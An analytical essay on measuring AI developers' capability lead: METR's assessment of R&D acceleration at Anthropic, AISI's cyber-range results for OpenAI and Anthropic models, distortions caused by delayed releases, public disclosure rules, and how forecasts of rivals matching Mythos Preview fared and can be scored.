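Letting outsiders examine unreleased models is a better way to learn about them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public example. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms of the assessment. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment.

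METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

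At 1.9 times the pace of progress before October 2025, a two-month delay in releasing an Anthropic model conceals as much progress as nearly four months would have brought at the old pace.

METR's work doesn't show whether Anthropic was pulling away from its rivals, because METR did not have the same access to OpenAI or Google. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. That could mean Anthropic had sped up more than the others. METR also gave two other possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The assessment was about general progress, not hacking.

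Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

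Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's judgement. The judgement may be less certain than the headline figure makes it seem, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The assessment did reveal a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

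The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close Anthropic's models were to the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### Zero Energy and a lead that became visible

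OpenAI's Astra shows how an internal advance can reach the public in stages. Axios reported that OpenAI delayed the model in early August because it had reached critical hacking abilities during safety testing. On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. By then, the public knew that OpenAI considered the model dangerous, but not how it compared with other models.

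In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on CyScenarioBench, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, Astra scored 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

GPT-5.5 scored 26% on CyScenarioBench in April. If the benchmark did not change, OpenAI's released models gained one percentage point between April and June. Someone who followed only those releases would have thought in August that progress had nearly stopped, even though OpenAI already had Astra.

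AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, on 1 December. It built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models, whose hacking safeguards AISI switched off. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release.

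| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved the range | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

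Only running time and cost can distinguish the two Astra models. The newer one took little more than a third as long as the older one. That probably reflects a real improvement, but running time also depends on how fast OpenAI's computers serve each model, and cost depends on the prices OpenAI sets.

AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range to hold for much longer. The models had some advantages, including the lack of a security team and a better starting position than AISI intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol still failed, so these conditions did not make the range easy for every strong model.

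AISI said on 1 December that it expected to test other companies' frontier models. A week later, its report on Kimi K3.1 Pro said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had failed all 12 attempts. Two equally capable models would produce a split of 12 to 0 less than once in a million comparisons. If Mythos 5 started from the same position as the OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly better at this kind of attack.

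This compares a June model with a November model, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic in November. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also introduced in June, failed the range too. AISI has not published a Zero Energy result for any newer Anthropic model or for any Google model. Anthropic may have had an internal model that could solve the range, and the cryptography findings make that more plausible, but no public score confirms it.

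### How holding models back distorts a measured lag

A lag measured by release dates combines two things: how far apart the companies' research is, and how long each company waits before releasing a finished model. For a leader and a follower that reach the same level:

lag by release = lag by completion + (follower's delay − leader's delay)

If both companies wait equally long before releasing a model, the gap between their release dates equals the true lag. Otherwise, the measured lag is wrong by the difference between the two delays.

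Suppose Firm Y always finishes an equally capable model three months after Firm X does, and releases it one month after finishing it. Firm X holds back its first model for five months and its second for two.

| | X finishes | X releases | Y finishes | Y releases | Lag by completion | Lag by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First models | 1 March | 1 August | 1 June | 1 July | 3 months | Y leads by 1 month |
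| Second models | 1 November | 1 January | 1 February | 1 March | 3 months | 2 months |

Y's research stayed three months behind X's throughout, and only X's release policy changed. A tracker that used release dates would still show Y going from one month ahead to two months behind.

The April launches show how large the error can be. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 16 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. But Anthropic's staff had received an early version 42 days before the announcement, and the earliest known use of GPT-5.5 outside OpenAI was about 14 days before its release. The gap between those earlier dates is about 44 days. This figure may also be wrong, because OpenAI's own staff must have had GPT-5.5 before its outside testers did, and Anthropic's early version may have been weaker than the one it announced.

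Estimates for open-weight models have the same problem. In July, AISI estimated that these models were four to seven months behind, measured between release dates. If closed-weight developers had waited an average of three months to release a finished model and open-weight developers had waited one, the lag between completion dates would have been six to nine months. Longer safety testing at OpenAI and Anthropic would make Chinese developers appear to catch up even if they weren't working any faster.

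Governments can also change release dates. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small number of companies on 26 June. *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the limited release as part of ongoing engagement with the US government, and Cyber Security News reports that the Trump administration had requested the staggered release on national security grounds. Two weeks earlier, the administration had used export controls to make Anthropic take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline. Someone tracking the companies' releases could easily mistake either decision for a change in their technical position.

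Trackers could correct for these delays if developers published the date each model first reached its final level of ability, but current rules do not require them to.

### What developers must disclose

Most disclosure rules take effect when a developer offers a model to others, and the rules on internal use require developers to report to officials rather than the public.

| Rule | When it applies | Who receives the details | What the public must get |
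|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, deployment | A developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | A transparency report |
| California's SB 53, internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A model reaches a computing threshold, then goes on the EU market | The European Commission | A list of covered models and, in some cases, a summary report |
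| Voluntary US framework | A developer offers access before release | The US government | Nothing |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these large developers deploy a model, they must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in a transparency report and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

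The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Anthropic could therefore give an unreleased model to AISI without publishing a report. Access for Project Glasswing's partners probably counts as deployment, since they used Mythos Preview to search their own software.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", so developers have some discretion over whether a better checkpoint under an existing name needs a new report. They may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

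The internal-use rule comes closest to covering models like those in the Axios report. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own frontier models. California exempts these summaries from its public records law. The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow, requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For hacking, it covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so a large improvement in how well a model helps human hackers could fall outside it.

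The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. The Commission could therefore learn of a model before its release. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so most of the Act's duties may not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research.

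OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report when they put a model on the market, but they publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require licensing, but the administration's actions that month suggest that companies could suffer for refusing a request. The Information reported in November that the administration would not release information about the framework. CAISI publishes some of its test results, but the public can't tell which models the government has examined under the framework or what it found.

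None of these rules appears to require a company to tell the public that an unreleased model has found a weakness in widely used cryptography. The December statement, OpenAI's August warning about Astra and Anthropic's agreement with METR were all voluntary.

### Secrecy and disclosure

The case for secrecy is strongest for the methods, because organisations need years to replace cryptography throughout their systems and intruders could use a published attack immediately. Publishing even the name of an affected algorithm would show other researchers, and their models, where to search. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

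Anthropic was much more open when the danger was lower. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that Anthropic's researchers had developed with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected a system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details without putting anyone at risk.

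Publication let outsiders check the work. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack such as the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A modest speed-up, like the AES result, is harder to check and often needs human experts even with a computer-checked proof. The public can't check the December findings by either method.

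In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in July, Green also argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at finding such weaknesses, because the world is already replacing its older public-key methods. Public attacks would show which of the new methods deserve trust. This is a good argument for openness about methods still under consideration, but a much weaker one for methods that already protect bank accounts.

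Withholding nearly everything also hurts defenders, because a company that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't decide which of its systems to fix first. Johnson describes how, without more information, people's speculation became increasingly dire, with some fearing that much of the internet would become vulnerable within days or weeks.

Anthropic and OpenAI defend continuing the research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, secrecy protects people only until another developer's model finds the same weaknesses. The two companies expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems, and many organisations will take longer. Whether that is soon enough depends on the capability lag, which outsiders can't estimate without knowing when the discoveries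 happened.

The companies therefore have less reason to withhold the dates than the methods. A date could help a competitor judge how quickly the models are improving, but it would not reveal how an attack works. The companies could at least publish cryptographic fingerprints of their reports, as Anthropic did in April for software flaws it could not yet describe. If they did this as soon as they made each new discovery, outsiders could later confirm the date.

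## Forecasts of catch-up time checked against what happened

Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026, the company and several outsiders had predicted when others would match Mythos Preview. Most of these forecasts could be checked by December, but whether they were right often depends on what counts as a match.

### Anthropic's estimate of six to 18 months

The best-known forecast came from Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models. Axios (2026) reported on 8 April that Graham expected other AI companies to release models with similar powers "as soon as six months or as far out as 18" from then. Counted from the announcement, that means between 7 October 2026 and 7 October 2027.

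On AISI's first tests, OpenAI caught up in 16 days, more than five months before the earliest date Graham had forecast. On Epoch AI's June index, however, GPT-5.5 had not caught up with the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners were using.

The forecast was still too long under the stricter test. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* later described Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol as very large leaps above the earlier trend and treated them as equally capable. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic's announcement. If GPT-5.6 Sol was the real match, OpenAI took less than half of the six months forecast.

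The forecast holds up better if Axios's April wording, "other AI companies", is taken literally as a plural. When Axios compared the estimate with AISI's results on 5 May, it wrote "another AI company". Refuting the April version takes at least two rivals rather than one. After OpenAI, Moonshot AI has the clearest independent evidence of a match. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, about six and a half months after Mythos Preview and therefore within Graham's window. Both wordings are paraphrases, so it is uncertain which one Graham meant.

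In another statement, quoted in an account of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Graham refers to a world where such capabilities are "broadly available in 6, 12, 24 months". Broad availability comes later than the first rival model, and Moonshot's downloadable weights fit that description better than GPT-5.5 does.

There were public signs in April that OpenAI was close to a match. The Axios newsletter that carried Graham's estimate also cited a source who said OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a few companies. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) quoted Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI was finding "similar results to Anthropic" with its own coding model. Altman had an interest in saying so, and the Axios source was wrong about the restricted release if the model was GPT-5.5, which went to ordinary subscribers. But a forecaster who gave these reports any weight should have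 allowed for a match within weeks.

On 2 June, Anthropic issued a new forecast that "many other AI companies" would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. This window opens on 2 December, eight weeks later than the April one, even though GPT-5.5 had come out between the two forecasts. The new window is later probably because many companies would take longer to catch up than one or two. It is too early to score this forecast, and Anthropic did not say how many companies count as "many".

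Graham's boldest prediction has held up best. In May, The Decoder quoted him as saying that within a year Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" beside newer models. By December, GPT-6 Astra had solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run. Claude Mythos 5 had failed all 12 of its attempts, and Anthropic considers that model modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

### Forecasts for open-weight and Chinese models

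Forecasts for open-weight models were more accurate. People in online discussions that April commonly estimated that these models trailed by six to nine months, which implies that they would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and January 2027.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), started from an estimate that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones in general ability. It concluded that adversaries could reach Mythos Preview's level "by November 2026 or sooner".

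The forecasting group Sentinel asked its panel when an open-source AI would have Mythos-level capabilities. The average answer on 13 April was 15 December 2026 (Sempere, 2026, *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*).

| Forecast | Predicted date | Compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro on cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Six to nine months for open-weight models | 7 October 2026 to 7 January 2027 | Correct |
| IAPS, Chinese models | November 2026 or sooner | Correct, with release in late October |
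| Sentinel, open-source models | 15 December 2026 | About six weeks too late, with weights in early November |

These results are good, but they depend on an indirect comparison. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges, but did not include Mythos Preview in that comparison. Since Mythos 5 is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview, Kimi K3.1 Pro probably passed Mythos Preview's level.

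AISI did not test exploit development in December, and results for that skill could reverse all three verdicts. If Kimi K3.1 Pro still falls short of Mythos Preview at exploit development, the lag is already eight months and growing. The November forecast would then have failed, and Sentinel's central date would probably be too early instead of too late.

Sentinel's 90% range ran from 17 May 2026 to 29 May 2028, which is wide enough to include almost any plausible outcome. The panel therefore deserves more credit for its central date than for the range. IAPS gave no probability, and the words "could" and "or sooner" make its forecast hard to prove wrong.

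Sentinel later forecast a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Fable by March 2027. A reader who asked whether the panel had become more pessimistic since April was told that the two forecasts seemed consistent. A rough calculation supports this. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, April's central date and upper limit imply a 65–70% chance of a match by March 2027. But the later question was about general ability, and a Chinese model could satisfy it without being open-weight.

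In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) urged governments in June to prepare for a world where everyone has a model at the level of Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, but gave no date, so the forecast can't be scored. AISI's December result brings part of that world closer. Running such a model on a desktop is still some way off, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AsiaOne puts in the class of models with three trillion parameters, is far too large for one.

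### How forecasters arrive at a date

**Extrapolating a trend** means fitting a line to past scores and extending it to see when it reaches a target score. Citizen Hacker's *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* did this for three tests, covering science questions, software engineering and hacking. It gave an 85% chance that publicly available models would match Mythos Preview on all three before the end of 2026. The page treats GPT-5.4 as OpenAI's leading model, so it was probably written before GPT-5.5's release on 23 April.

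For hacking, the target was Mythos Preview's 83.1% on CyberGym. GPT-5.5 scored 1.3 points below it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored half a point above it. CyberGym is nearly saturated, so differences this small can determine whether a forecast comes true without showing that one model is better at hacking than another.

The science test has a different weakness, which is that models with nearly equal scores can still differ in hacking ability. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was already within 0.2 points of Mythos Preview on the test, less than one question out of 198. But in XBOW's tests, Gemini found at most about five flaws for each one it missed, while Mythos Preview found about 11.

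Citizen Hacker's main projections used only five or six data points for each line. The paper also put the open-weight GLM-5.1 ahead of the closed-weight Claude Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, by 68.7% to 66.6%. Epoch AI later used an updated score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which puts it ahead of GLM-5.1.

The same tracker measured how long open-weight models took to match each new level on a programming benchmark, and found the delay had shrunk from 440 days to 106. With a 106-day delay, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability by 22 July. Kimi K3 came out six days earlier and fell well short of Mythos Preview.

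Trend extrapolation fails mainly because it can't predict jumps, and after a jump, forecasters don't know which slope to use. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an example from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's general index, on which Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier.

| Trend used | Points per year | Time to gain another eight points |
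|---|---|---|
| Before Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 6.1 months |
| From Opus 4.5 onwards | 28.8 | 3.3 months |
| From Opus 4.6 onwards | 67.4 | 1.4 months |

The steepest slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Forecasting from that slope assumes that the model's jump is the new normal pace, whereas using the first slope treats the jump as a single exception.

**Applying a past lag** is simpler. The forecaster adds the usual delay to the date when the leader reached a level:

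expected date = leader's release date + past lag

IAPS reached its November forecast for Mythos Preview by assuming a lag of seven months. Using the same method, it forecast that adversaries could reach the level of Claude Opus 4.6 by September, but they did so sooner. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks in June, and Kimi K3 slightly exceeded Opus 4.6's average on The Last Ones in July. The seven-month lag was therefore too long for Opus 4.6 and nearly right for Mythos Preview.

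This pattern fits AISI's warning in July that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jumps. A four-month lag would have put a match with Mythos Preview in early August, more than two months before Kimi K3.1 Pro. A seven-month lag would have put it on 7 November, which was close. Forecasts based on past lags can be too short or too long, because a jump may be unusually hard to copy, or rivals may already be about to make the same one, as OpenAI was in April.

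Estimates of computing power and training plans could have shown that OpenAI was close to catching up. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Mythos had about ten trillion parameters and that "Spud", OpenAI's code name for GPT-5.5, had six to seven trillion, based on the memory of the chips that would probably run them. The commenter thought both might use a similar number of parameters for each token, which is a better guide than total size to how much computing a model needs to run.

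If that estimate was right, the two companies were working at a similar scale, and a quick match was unsurprising. But neither company publishes its model sizes, so the estimate depends on guesses about hardware, design and cost. Even accurate sizes would not show how well a company had trained its model or when it would finish.

Computing power may be more useful for judging whether a trend can continue. According to the reply to the reader in the exchange about the two Sentinel forecasts, a shortage of chips was the main thing that could keep Chinese models from following the trend. The shortage had not prevented Kimi K3.1 Pro from achieving a match on ranges by October, but it could still delay later matches.

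**Asking experts** can add knowledge that isn't in any data set. Graham knew Mythos Preview well, but the forecast depended on OpenAI's unreleased work, which he had probably seen much less of. Experts at a developer also have reasons to shade their estimates, because a long lead flatters the company and a short one makes its warnings more urgent. Combining many people's answers, as Sentinel does, reduces the effect of individual mistakes. It doesn't help much when nobody on the panel knows what a secretive company is about to release, or when panelists define "Mythos-level" differently.

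### When the wording decides the answer

On Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet with play money, two questions about Mythos Preview went wrong in opposite ways. *Manifold's Stephen Casper*, named after an AI safety researcher, asks whether a system with comparable cyber capabilities will be widely available by the end of 2026. Users put the chance at 90%.

The question is to be resolved by "relevant experts, technical benchmarks, or industry consensus", but it specifies no expert, test or score. In mid-June, someone could have answered Yes, because AISI had found GPT-5.5 similar to Mythos Preview and any subscriber could use GPT-5.5. They could also have answered "not yet", because Epoch AI had just found Mythos Preview much better at exploit development. The question also leaves open whether a model counts as available if its safeguards block most hacking requests.

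The other question, Manifold's *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available*, has exact thresholds. A publicly available model must match Mythos Preview's scores on at least three of five programming benchmarks. GPT-5.5 beat the Terminal-Bench 2.0 threshold by 0.7 points but fell 19 points short on SWE-Bench Pro. This question is much easier to judge, but because it is about programming, the answer would be a poor guide to hacking ability. It also doesn't require a rival to catch up, since Anthropic could settle it by releasing a strong enough model of its own.

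Even with clear thresholds, the users' expectations varied considerably. One saved copy of the page shows an average date of 25 July and a 14% chance of November or later, while another shows 4 September and 37%.

Model names can also make forecasts harder to check. *Stokastic's Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*, from a betting site, describes two sets of markets on when Anthropic would release Mythos. The markets had their own rules about names and public access, so Fable 5.1 triggered a payout in one set and Mythos 5.1 triggered none in either. One contract expired a few hours before Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, but the model would still have had to meet the public access rule if it had been announced in time.

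### A question with one answer

A good forecasting question should let two people who disagree about Mythos Preview agree on how to settle the bet. Here is an example for open-weight models:

> Will an open-weight model complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones in at least six of its first ten attempts, matching or beating the result AISI reported on 13 May 2026 for the newer Claude Mythos Preview checkpoint? AISI must run the test on the same version of the range, using the weights as the developer first released them, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt and no human help. The answer is Yes if AISI publishes such a result by 23:59 UTC on 30 June 2027, and No otherwise.

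The Last Ones is a reasonable choice because AISI has already published Mythos Preview's result, the token limit and the number of attempts. Requiring the original weights rules out versions that another company has trained further for hacking. Naming the May checkpoint also matters because the earlier one finished only three attempts.

Even with this question, the result depends heavily on chance. A model with a true success rate of 60% would finish at least six of ten attempts only about 63% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would do so about 17% of the time. Lowering the threshold to five would raise those chances to about 83% and 37%. More attempts would make the result more reliable, but AISI usually runs ten, so a question that requires 50 may never be resolved.

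The final rule also has a drawback. If AISI stops using The Last Ones because it is too easy for newer models, the answer will be No even if an open-weight model could meet the threshold. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both how good the models will be and whether AISI will publish. Letting a judge decide from other evidence would avoid this, but it would bring back the problem with the loose Manifold question.

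Now compare a loose version: "Will an open-weight model match Mythos by the end of 2026?"

| How a judge reads it | Evidence by 8 December 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Match Mythos 5 at attacking networks | AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable on three ranges | Yes |
| Match Mythos Preview at exploit development | Kimi K3 reached full code execution on none of 41 flaws, and AISI did not test its successor on this | No, without new results |
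| Match the newest model called Mythos | AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, but Anthropic had since announced Mythos 5.1 | No, without new results |

None of these readings is unreasonable, and the choice between them can matter more to a forecaster's record than the forecast itself. A common way to score a forecast, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. Lower is better. For someone who gave the loose question a 90% chance:

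score if judged Yes = (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01

score if judged No = (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Always answering 50% earns a score of 0.25. The same forecast could therefore look excellent or far worse than that baseline, depending on which skill the judge had in mind.
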